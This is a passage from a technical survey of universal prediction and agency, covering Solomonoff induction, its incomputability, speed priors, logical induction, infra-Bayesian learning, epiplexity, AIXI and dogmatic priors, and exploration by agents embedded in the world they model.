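This bound is tighter than the earlier one, which grows with the full length of the rival's code. A billion random digits make a predictor's code very long, but they carry almost no information about tomorrow's weather, so they give it no advantage over M^q. A predictor would have an advantage if its code contained tomorrow's weather, but nobody can write that code today. Ebtekar and colleagues support this with a second theorem, which shows that predictors designed by an r-bit procedure, even one that uses coin flips, contain on average at most about r bits of new information about the data.

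Theorem 3 makes no assumption about the world, and an adversary may choose the data. But it does depend on several other things:

- **Unlimited computation.** The learner can run every program for as long as it likes.
- **Log loss.** If the learner has to commit to 0 or 1 each time and the score is the number of mistakes, an adversary can make it wrong every time. One of the two rivals "always 0" and "always 1" is then right at least half the time.
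- **A small constant.** Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a suitable basic machine keeps c small, and that the exact choice matters little once q holds the interpreters.
- **Engineers who are part of the computable world.** To conclude that nobody could build a much better predictor, one has to assume that the people who design predictors are themselves computational processes working from q.

The learner's predictions also depend on whether it treats its past as part of the current sequence or as background to a new one. If it has seen a long run of zeros in one continuing sequence, its probability for a 1 next tends to zero as the run grows. If the same zeros sit on the tape q and the learner starts a new sequence, its probability for a 1 never falls below some fixed positive level, because it now competes with rivals on the new sequence alone, and some of them predict a 1. Ebtekar and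 colleagues prefer the continuing version for minimising total loss, and the fresh start for a separate guarantee on each new task.

The vantage point improves on asking which machine is natural, because it ties the choice of language to the learner's situation. But two learners with different information will make different predictions, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that either will be accurate.

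### Why no computer can run it

Calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs print x. Some programs run for an enormously long time before printing anything, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that never print. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate how long the wait can be with simple machines. Among those with five internal states, the longest-running one that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, the known record is far too large to write out in digits.

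A computer can still approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight whenever that program prints x. The estimate never falls, but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it is. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such estimates, and the ratio can rise or fall as both estimates grow. The estimated probability of the next bit might be 0.9 after a day and 0.2 after a year, with no way to tell which is closer to the true value.

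Sterkenburg presents Putnam's diagonal argument as a conflict between two requirements for a universal predictor, that it eventually succeed on every computable sequence and that a computer be able to run it. No predictor meets both, because a computer that can run the predictor can also generate a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability.

Laplace's rule, for example, starts by giving both bits probability 1/2, so the sequence can start with 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so 1 comes next because it is less likely, and both bits have probability 1/2 again. Continuing this way produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the same alternating sequence on which Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 50 bits. Adding a program that recognises alternation would improve Laplace's rule, but the improved predictor would fail on a different sequence.

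Solomonoff's predictor succeeds on every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable. Some sequence defeats it, but no computer can generate that sequence, because doing so would require computing the predictor's exact predictions. Sterkenburg also considers whether a universal method could exist under a looser standard, which admits every predictor that a computer can approach in the limit. Putnam's argument applies again to this larger class, so no predictor in it is universal for the whole class.

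A computer can approach the predictions, but that doesn't help much either. Anyone who has to predict by a deadline must stop improving the estimate at some point. If they use a computable rule to decide when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and there is some computable sequence that it fails to predict.

### Is it an ideal for machine learning?

Solomonoff accepted that his predictor was incomputable and proposed it as a "gold standard" that practical systems could approximate. Sterkenburg doubts that this gives researchers any guidance. Any learning method that a computer can run counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor under some choice of reference machine and limits on computation, so the standard doesn't separate good methods from bad ones. It also doesn't specify which of the infinitely many versions of the predictor to approximate, or which approximations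 do better with the data people actually have. Every approximation also lacks the one property that distinguishes the original, its success on all computable sequences. Sterkenburg thinks the standard amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

The two standard replies to the objections also conflict. Defenders answer the objection about the choice of machine by saying that all versions of the prior converge, and the objection about incomputability by saying that the prior can be approximated. But Sterkenburg notes that two computable approximations need not converge with each other, even on unlimited data from a computable source.

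Sterkenburg also denies that Solomonoff induction provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Rathmanner and Hutter think it does, because treating long programs equally leads to a preference for short ones. Sterkenburg replies that the predictor is reliable because it gives some weight to every hypothesis, and that simplicity plays no part. The coin also doesn't have to be fair. Feeding flips of a biased coin to all the suitable universal machines produces exactly the same set of predictors, even though two programs of equal length can then have different weights.

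Any prior over all computer programs must favour short ones to some extent. At most 1,000 programs can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, so sufficiently long programs must all have very little. But a prior can satisfy this and still favour longer programs over shorter ones among the first trillion. Sterkenburg's argument is therefore sound about eventual success, but the size of the error bound depends on how much weight the prior gives the true process. A preference for short programs keeps the bound small when the true process has a short program in the learner's language. The two sides in the debate over the no-free-lunch theorems disagreed about whether real processes have such short programs.

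Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem avoids part of this criticism. It applies to each finite sequence, so it doesn't rely on convergence, and it specifies which information the reference machine should have. But nobody can run the predictor it describes. They argue that the predictors able to exploit this would be useless in practice, because calculating M^q well enough to construct a sequence that defeats it would take longer than any computable function of the sequence's length.

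### What approximation preserves

Li and Teng calculate how much of the guarantee remains when a predictor only approximates the ideal mixture. They measure the gap by η, the extra log loss in bits that the approximation suffers on average when environments come up as often as the prior implies. In a particular environment μ, the bound on total squared error then grows from the order of K(μ) to the order of

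K(μ) + η × 2^K(μ).

The second term can be huge even when η is tiny, and Li and Teng prove that it is unavoidable in the worst case. Their construction uses an opening string that has a very low probability under the mixture, say 2^−30, but that one particular environment always produces. A faulty predictor matches the mixture everywhere else, but after this string it treats the next million bits as coin tosses. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss, and only one history in a billion reaches them, so η is below a thousandth of a bit. But in the environment that always produces this string, all million predictions are useless.

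The approximation adds error of only order η on average when environments are weighted by the prior. If some environments come up in use up to C times as often as the prior implies, the added error is at most of order log C + Cη. A predictor can therefore do very well on average and still fail badly in rare environments. Extra training on a rare but important kind of task can help prevent such failures.

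These results don't make universal prediction by a computer possible. If a computable predictor kept η finite forever, its total error would be finite on every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out. This obstacle doesn't arise over a fixed number of observations. A computer can run a finite list of programs with a time limit on each, and the log(1/w) bound then holds against every program on the list that finishes in time. If the loop that prints 01 is among them and keeps its weight of 2^−50, the learner still loses at most 50 bits on the alternating sequence.

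## Which prior suits a learner with limited computing power?

A learner with limited computing power should favour hypotheses that it can find and run, even when shorter ones fit the data equally well. The universal prior ignores running time. If one program predicts tomorrow's weather in a second and another is ten bits shorter but takes a billion years, the prior gives the slow program about a thousand times more weight. The learner also has to find a good program before it can run one, and there are over a quadrillion 50-bit programs.

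### Program length against running time

Levin search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, looks for a program that prints some given data, without knowing the program's length or running time in advance. It works in phases. In phase i it runs every program of at most i bits, and a program of ℓ bits gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps. Every program's time doubles from one phase to the next, and each extra bit of length halves it. A program that needs t steps to print the data therefore finishes once i reaches

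ℓ + log₂ t.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) call this sum the program's Kt-cost in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. Doubling the running time raises the Kt-cost by as much as adding one bit to the program's length.

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber derived a prior from this kind of search and called it the speed prior. It gives a program the weight 2^(−2ℓ)/t, up to a constant factor. Filan and colleagues propose a variant with the weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, which is 2 to the power of minus the Kt-cost. As with the universal prior, the probability of a string is the sum of the weights of the programs that print it.

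Suppose program A is 50 bits long and takes 2^40 steps (about a trillion), while program B is 70 bits long and takes 2^10 steps (about a thousand).

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2^−50 | 2^−70 | A, by about a million to one |
| Filan and colleagues' variant | 2^−90 | 2^−80 | B, by about a thousand to one |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^−140 | 2^−150 | A, by about a thousand to one |

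The variant reverses the universal prior's ranking. Schmidhuber's version doesn't reverse it here, because it counts length twice, but it would if B were only 60 bits long.

Levin search finds B in phase 80, after about 2 × 10^26 steps in total. A machine that executes a billion billion steps per second would need six years to find B and about 7,000 years to reach A in phase 90.

### The cost in predictive power

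If a program of ℓ bits prints a sequence in t steps, the learner's total log loss on that sequence is at most ℓ + log₂ t under the time-penalized variant and at most ℓ under the universal prior. For example, if a 50-bit loop prints the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … at one step per bit, the variant's bound is about 60 bits after a thousand observations and 70 after a million, while the universal prior's bound stays at 50.

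Filan and colleagues bound the errors of both speed priors on sequences that some program generates in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length n. On these sequences, the number of errors grows at most in proportion to log n for both priors. When the sequence involves chance, the variant makes at most on the order of √(n log n) more errors than a predictor that knows the true probabilities, provided that a program can estimate those probabilities in polynomial time.

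No such bound is known for Schmidhuber's version. A program that prints n coin tosses must contain about n bits. Since this version counts program length twice, it assigns the tosses a probability of about 2^(−2n), although their true probability is 2^(−n).

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on computing time, any sequence | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Upper bound on computing time, sequences generated in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |
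| Errors on those sequences | order log n | order log n |
| Extra errors when chance is involved | no known bound | order √(n log n) |

Both priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff induction, but neither runs in polynomial time on every sequence, because both learn every sequence generated in polynomial time. Putnam's diagonal argument shows that any predictor that always runs in polynomial time fails on at least one such sequence.

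A speed prior also assumes that the world is probably quick to compute. Under the variant, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t. An earlier proposal by Vladimir Vovk runs in polynomial time, but the user has to set limits on program size and running time beforehand, and it can fail on anything that exceeds them.

### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

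A learner that can't finish its calculations is uncertain about facts that already follow from what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so the laws of probability require at least as much confidence in it as in 1 + 1 = 2. Strict coherence therefore requires a reasoner to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that estimates made with limited resources can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation too.

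Garrabrant and colleagues replace the ban on Dutch books with a weaker ban. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 50% means anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Each day, programs called traders buy and sell shares based on the prices, while a slow process proves one theorem after another.

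A trader's holdings have a value on each day under each assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems proved by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader can exploit its prices.

For example, suppose the price of 1 + 1 = 2 stays at 50 cents forever, and the proof arrives on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day never risks more than $50, and after day 100 it gains 50 cents every day. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will prove. If "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents together cost $5 and will be worth at least $10.

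Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can meet the criterion. Their algorithm adds more traders to a weighted mixture every day and looks for prices at which the mixture can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders have to respond continuously to price changes, so between a price at which the mixture buys and one at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither.

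The resulting probabilities converge, and in the limit they are coherent. The reasoner also learns to trust theorems long before they are proved. Suppose a program can quickly write down a series of theorems whose proofs take one day, ten days, a hundred days and so on. From some point on, the reasoner gives the nth theorem a probability close to 1 on day n. If no program of similar speed can predict distant digits of π better than chance, the reasoner learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

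### Choices for a bounded agent

Logical induction assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π. Bayesian decision theory recommends calculating the digit and then choosing, which is probably impossible in practice. Yet if no feasible method predicts such digits better than chance, taking the 0.6 seems rational.

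Their theory covers an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. In each round, every hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward. The agent makes its own choice and states an estimate of the reward it will get. It has to meet two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations. In these tests, the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

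Oesterheld and colleagues summarise this as testing each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often. The formal version exempts any hypothesis that promises more reward than the agent's own estimate only finitely many times.

Suppose each round offers a choice between a known reward x, which varies from round to round, and a new distant binary digit of π. The hypothesis "take x and expect x" always earns the reward it predicts, so the agent can't go on rejecting it, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. "Take the digit and expect 0.49" earns slightly more than it predicts on average, as does the same hypothesis with 0.499, so the agent's estimates must also approach at least 1/2. Because its rewards have to match its estimates, the agent ends up taking the digit when x is below 1/2 and x when it is above.

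Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that keeps promising too much runs out of money. Small allowances let every hypothesis bid again later. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

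### Guarantees without deadlines

These two theories guarantee good behaviour only in the long run. A logical inductor could set absurd prices for the first billion days and still meet the criterion, because its prices over any finite number of days don't affect whether it meets the criterion.

Nor can any program take a statement and a level below 100% and calculate a deadline after which the price must stay above that level if the statement is provable. If one could, every unprovable statement would eventually miss a deadline, because its price settles below 100%. Searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time would then tell us whether any given statement is provable, and no program can do that in general. ARCHES also notes that the theory doesn't estimate how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

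A better hypothesis can take a very long time to win an auction. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose hypothesis 1 reliably delivers a reward of 0.4 and bids that much, while hypothesis 1,000 would deliver 0.5. Hypothesis 1,000 can't win until its allowances add up to 0.4, which takes more than 10^170,000 rounds. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) shortens the wait to about 40 billion rounds, but the agent may then overestimate its rewards by more along the way.

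Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify how best to spend, for instance, ten hours of computing on any given problem. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality sets a standard for a particular machine, but designing an agent that meets it is hard in general. The speed priors give bounds for every finite sequence, but require an impractical amount of computation. Each of these theories therefore leaves out something essential for a hyper-rational learner, which has to learn from limited data in limited time.

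### When no hypothesis is true

A limited learner can't assume that the truth is among its hypotheses, because the world contains the learner itself and other agents of similar complexity. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to play well against everything in the class may itself be outside the class. If both players use such a strategy, each faces an opponent that none of its hypotheses describes.

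Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues warn that a Bayesian agent can then become confident in something false (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). The usual remedy is to aim only to do about as well as the best strategy in a given class. According to Kosoy and Pathak, this often takes too much computation, and in many settings that involve actions it also takes too much data.

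Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and colleagues, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent assigns no probabilities to which one is correct. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The agent picks the action with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set.

For example, suppose that machine 1 pays between 0.4 and 0.9 on average, and machine 2 between 0.5 and 0.6. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses machine 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.5. A Bayesian who spreads probability evenly over each range expects 0.65 from machine 1 and 0.55 from machine 2, and chooses machine 1. If machine 1 pays 0.8 on average, the infra-Bayesian agent earns at least 0.2 less per play than the Bayesian.

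Updating is more complicated than in Bayes' rule. An agent may choose a plan because it does tolerably in every case, and then want to abandon it when an observation rules some cases out and changes which remaining case is worst. To prevent this, the agent stores each distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, and values a plan with return f at

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

When an observation rules out some possible histories, the procedure adds their expected return to b, so that this return still counts. If each set contains a single distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

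Aryal and colleagues built a first small implementation, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than standard reinforcement-learning agents.

The theory has gone further for bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees an outcome. In Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), an adversary may in each round choose the outcome's distribution from the set that the true hypothesis allows. Regret is the gap between the learner's total reward and what someone who knew the true hypothesis could have guaranteed. Kosoy found a learner whose regret over T rounds is of order √T for a large class of such problems, but left open the question of when it could run efficiently.

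Kosoy and Pathak answer this for a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear. Their simplest learner plays one option for a whole block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the region it currently treats as possible, the learner enlarges that region. It doesn't have to learn about possibilities that the adversary never uses. Its regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3), and a refined version reaches order √T in polynomial time. For a million rounds, these are about 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring other factors. Several slight generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so efficient learners for them are very unlikely.

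Infra-Bayesianism still requires one of the learner's partial descriptions of the world to be correct. But a learner is much more likely to have a correct partial description than a correct complete one.

### What a limited learner can extract from data

Computing limits also change what there is to learn in a dataset. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. Among these, they pick the program P* that minimises

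length of P + expected log loss of P on the data.

The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure the limited observer can find. The remaining log loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to that observer.

A pseudorandom generator shows the difference from the classical theory. Suppose it turns a secret 128-bit key into a million bits. A learner with unlimited computation can work out the key, so its total loss is at most 128 bits plus the length of the generator's code. If the generator is secure, as cryptographers believe good ones are, a learner restricted to polynomial time has a total loss of nearly a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that such data have almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The limited learner does best to treat the data as coin tosses, even though a very simple program produced them.

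Limited computing power can also give a learner more to learn. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate the grid exactly, but a limited one does better to learn which shapes emerge, how they move and what happens when they collide. These patterns take longer to describe than the rules. Similarly, the game-playing program AlphaZero learned from only the rules of a game and a short training algorithm, yet its trained network contains a great deal of usable information.

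Even the order of the data matters. Language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although in classical information theory both orders contain the same total information.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a network's training, for instance as the area under the loss curve above its final level. They report that the estimates track performance on later tasks. But epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. Their existence proof, which assumes that certain cryptographic functions exist, shows only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, which is far slower than it seems to grow in some natural data.

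### Deep physics from a few frames of video

In the essay *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. He meant that relativity would be one of the theories under consideration, not the leading one.

A learner with unlimited computation would trivially have general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, because the universal prior gives some weight to every computable theory before the first frame. Three uncompressed images of 640 by 480 pixels contain about 22 million bits, but relativity changes Newton's prediction for the apple by only about one part in a billion, far less than a pixel. Both theories predict the same images, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them where the prior put them.

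*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that even if the frames contain enough information, the inference would need too much computation. Discovering gravity takes many steps that build on one another, and a system can skip a step only if it already has the knowledge that step would provide.

Levin search gives a rough idea of how much computation a learner needs if it starts from nothing. A machine that had executed a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would now be in about phase 110. Printing 22 million bits takes more than 2^24 steps, so only programs of up to about 85 bits would have had time to finish. That is roughly eleven characters of text, far too few for a theory of gravity and a description of the scene.

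A superintelligence would not have to search blindly, though. The essay compares the problem to finding the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities, which it says would take longer than the lifespan of the universe. Trying every route would take that long, but programs that exploit the problem's structure have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. The essay concedes that such problems don't prove a limit on practical learning, and that discovering gravity may take few steps. Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the number of steps needed.

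Prior knowledge makes the largest difference. A learner with a physics library can specify relativity with a short pointer, in the sense of Ebtekar and colleagues' information vantage point. The essay rightly argues that built-in knowledge, including a good inductive bias, has to come from somewhere, but it can come from other data, long before the webcam is switched on. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore implausible for a limited learner that starts from nothing, but a learner that already knows mathematics and some physics would have done most of the necessary learning before the first frame.

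## Does ideal prediction lead to ideal action?

Ideal prediction does not by itself lead to ideal action. A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever they predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. It can therefore settle on poor behaviour, predict its consequences perfectly, and never discover that other behaviour would have brought more reward.

### How AIXI chooses

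AIXI is Marcus Hutter's combination of the universal prior with planning for maximum expected reward. It acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. For a lifetime of m cycles, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines its choice in one line:

aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ_q 2^(−length(q))

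The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

1. Each q is a program that plays the part of the environment on the reference machine. The last sum covers every program that would respond to the actions a₁ … aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ. Shorter programs count for more, as in the universal prior, and programs that conflict with the past drop out.
2. The bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
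3. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent will learn as it goes. Each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each maximum picks the best action given what the agent will know by then.
4. The argmax returns the first action of the best plan.

A scaled-down approximation of AIXI learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Hutter argued that AIXI itself "would be able to learn any learnable task", which would make it a mathematical solution to the problem of AI. He had made a similar claim in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), but only if the optimality theorems for prediction carried over to agents, and they mostly don't.

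### What an agent never finds out

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left one always pays 0.6. The agent gives probability 1/4 to the hypothesis that the right one always pays 1, and 3/4 to the hypothesis that it always pays nothing. With ten rounds to live, pressing left throughout earns 6. Trying the right button first is worth

1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × (9 × 0.6) = 6.55,

so the agent tries it. With three rounds to live, the same calculation gives 1.65 against 1.8, and the agent never touches the right button. It may be passing up a better reward, but given its beliefs this is the correct choice.

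If the pessimistic hypothesis is instead that pressing the right button permanently breaks both buttons, then over m rounds, trying the right button is worth m/4 and staying with the left is worth 0.6m. The agent therefore always presses the left button, however large m is. Pressing the left button gives no evidence about the right one, so the probabilities never change from 1/4 and 3/4.

AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that its estimate of the reward it will get by following its current policy converges to the true value. This theorem doesn't cover actions that AIXI doesn't take.

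### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter turn this weakness into a general construction. Take any policy π that a computer can carry out, where a policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it zero reward for ever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The dogmatic prior mixes the two:

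ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is a small number such as 0.01. The weights needn't sum to 1, and after rescaling they are about 99% for ν and 1% for ξ. The result still gives positive weight to every environment in the class, so it is a valid universal prior.

Value ranges from 0 to 1. While the agent follows π, the two components, ν and ξ, make the same predictions, so their relative weights never change. Departing from π has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its weighted average value is at most about 0.0099. Following π is therefore the only optimal choice whenever its expected value exceeds 0.01.

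An agent with this prior predicts almost as well as one with ξ. Because ξ′ is at least ε/2 times ξ, its total log loss exceeds that of ξ by at most log₂(200), or 7.6 bits. But the same change of prior can make an agent lose nearly all the reward it could have received. The choice of reference machine therefore matters much more for AIXI than for a predictor, whose total loss it increases by at most a constant.

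Requiring the machine to be natural doesn't clearly help. If the policy π is simple, such as "do nothing", the machine behind the dogmatic prior and an ordinary machine can each imitate the other with a short interpreter. The dogmatic machine would therefore pass a test of naturalness based on interpreter length, although Leike and Hutter regard it as unnatural.

They also construct a prior under which every action looks equally good to an agent with a fixed lifetime, because the prior's machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits from the program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic construction to cases where the mixture is not itself one of the environments, by giving each environment a heavily weighted twin that punishes any departure from π.

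### Is AIXI optimal?

| Sense of "optimal" | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Best possible in the true environment | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| No rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy meets this standard |
| Highest score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure | The ranking depends on the reference machine |
| Gap from the best possible value shrinks to zero in every computable environment | No agent can achieve this |
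| Average gap shrinks to zero in every computable environment | Possible with extra exploration, but AIXI fails |

One of Hutter's main results about AIXI was that it meets the second standard, Pareto optimality. Leike and Hutter show that every policy meets this standard if the class contains all computable environments. If a rival chooses differently from a policy at some point, the class contains an environment that rewards the policy's choice with 1 for ever and the rival's with 0 for ever. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well as the policy in all of them.

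AIXI still gets the highest score on the intelligence measure if the measure and the agent use the same machine. If they use different machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, gets a nearly perfect score if the measure uses the right machine for that policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

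A dogmatic prior can make an agent fail even at easy tasks. If an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, such a prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half, because the agent expects to be punished later for deviating. An agent that cares only about the next reward is not deterred by later punishment, and it does succeed at prediction. Bayesian agents also do well in some environments where no mistake is permanent, provided they plan further and further ahead over time.

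### What exploration can repair

An agent can escape a dogmatic prior if something other than expected reward makes it experiment. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent adds periods of deliberate exploration to Bayesian planning. In every computable environment, the average gap between its value and the best possible value tends to zero, whichever reference machine it uses.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, at each moment, it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation. If the agent is in an inescapable trap, the best possible value is also low, so the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value closes. BayesExp must even take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In the two-button example, the agent has to explore to discover that the right button gives a reward of 1, but it also breaks both buttons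 by exploring.

Thompson sampling is another remedy. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were real, then draws again. Jan Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that such an agent becomes optimal in expectation in the long run. Its regret also grows more slowly than time if, among other conditions, it can recover from its mistakes. A mentor can supply some of the missing experience instead. Golden Handcuffs, a 2026 proposal by Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen, lets a mentor guide the agent's exploration and take over when the agent's expected reward falls too low.

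So exploration can replace a good prior when mistakes are reversible. If some mistakes are permanent, the agent has to know something about them before it acts, and that knowledge can only come from its prior or a teacher.

### Acting on an approximate predictor

Any agent we can build will only approximate the universal mixture, and its actions determine where the approximation matters. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (October 2026), Suwandi measures the harm this approximation causes. The predictor trains on fixed-length episodes, with environments drawn from the prior and actions chosen by a fixed training policy. On average, its log loss per episode exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most η bits.

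A different policy then takes over, perhaps one that a planner chose by consulting the predictor. Let κ be the largest factor by which any situation is more common under the new policy than under the training policy, where a situation means a history together with the next action. In an environment μ, the total expected squared error is at most

2 ln 2 × (K(μ) + κ × η × 2^K(μ)).

With κ = 1 this has the same form as Li and Teng's bound for a passive predictor. Suwandi proves that the product can't be avoided in general. For infinitely many computable environments, some predictor meets the training condition and still makes errors of this order, even if the predictor is required to be computable.

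For example, suppose an environment accounts for one training episode in 1,000, and the training policy takes a certain action in one episode in 100. A situation that requires both occurs once in 100,000 training episodes. If the deployed agent always takes that action, an error that had almost no effect on training now occurs in every episode in that environment. The two rarities multiply only if the agent has already seen evidence of which environment it is in. If all environments look alike until the final step, the rarity of the environment adds nothing.

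Planning makes this worse because it favors actions that the predictor overrates. Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 twenty times and then wins or loses. Every sequence of choices wins half the time, except twenty zeros, which wins a quarter of the time. The predictor is correct except that it gives twenty zeros a three-quarters chance of winning. If the training policy chose at random, it tried this sequence about once in a million episodes, so η is less than a millionth of a bit. The planner still picks twenty zeros because that sequence has the highest predicted chance of winning.

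If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and κ covers both the planner's policy and the best one, the planner earns at most √(2 ln 2 × κη) less than the best policy, on average over the prior. With κ = 100 and η = 0.0001, that is about 0.12. If a policy has a small chance of reaching situations that training never covered, the error in its estimated value grows by only about that chance.

Suwandi measures performance against an agent that plans with the ideal mixture. If the prior is dogmatic, an agent that approximates the mixture perfectly will be just as dogmatic. The theorems do not establish whether any trained network achieves a small η in this sense.

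### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI also models the world as if the agent were outside it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect to be simulated by the game. A real agent runs on hardware that obeys the same physics as everything else, and its actions can damage or change that hardware.

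The most direct repair treats actions and observations as one sequence and applies the universal prior to all of it. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Its hypotheses can explain actions and observations by the same laws, but AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything those hypotheses describe. They therefore ask what happens if an adversary picks the actions.

One example is an environment that simply repeats each action back as the next observation. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident of this pattern, because the probability it assigns to the correct observation keeps dropping below a fixed level less than 1. Switching to Solomonoff's rescaled version of the prior is enough for the predictor to learn every deterministic environment of this kind. Nobody knows whether a similar result holds for environments that involve chance,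 or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure itself.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach that adds a "reflective oracle". This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the likely output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and may answer at random in borderline cases. With it, an AIXI-like agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so those environments can contain agents like itself. The agent still needs unlimited computing power.

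*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work with agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent. The hard part is ensuring that the true universe has positive prior weight, because two players who learn about each other can each fall outside the other's hypotheses, as in Kosoy and Pathak's example. Adding the missing policy to one player's hypotheses changes that player's best response, which may then be missing from the other's hypotheses, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a universal predictor that avoids this regress, because its hypotheses already include universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor.

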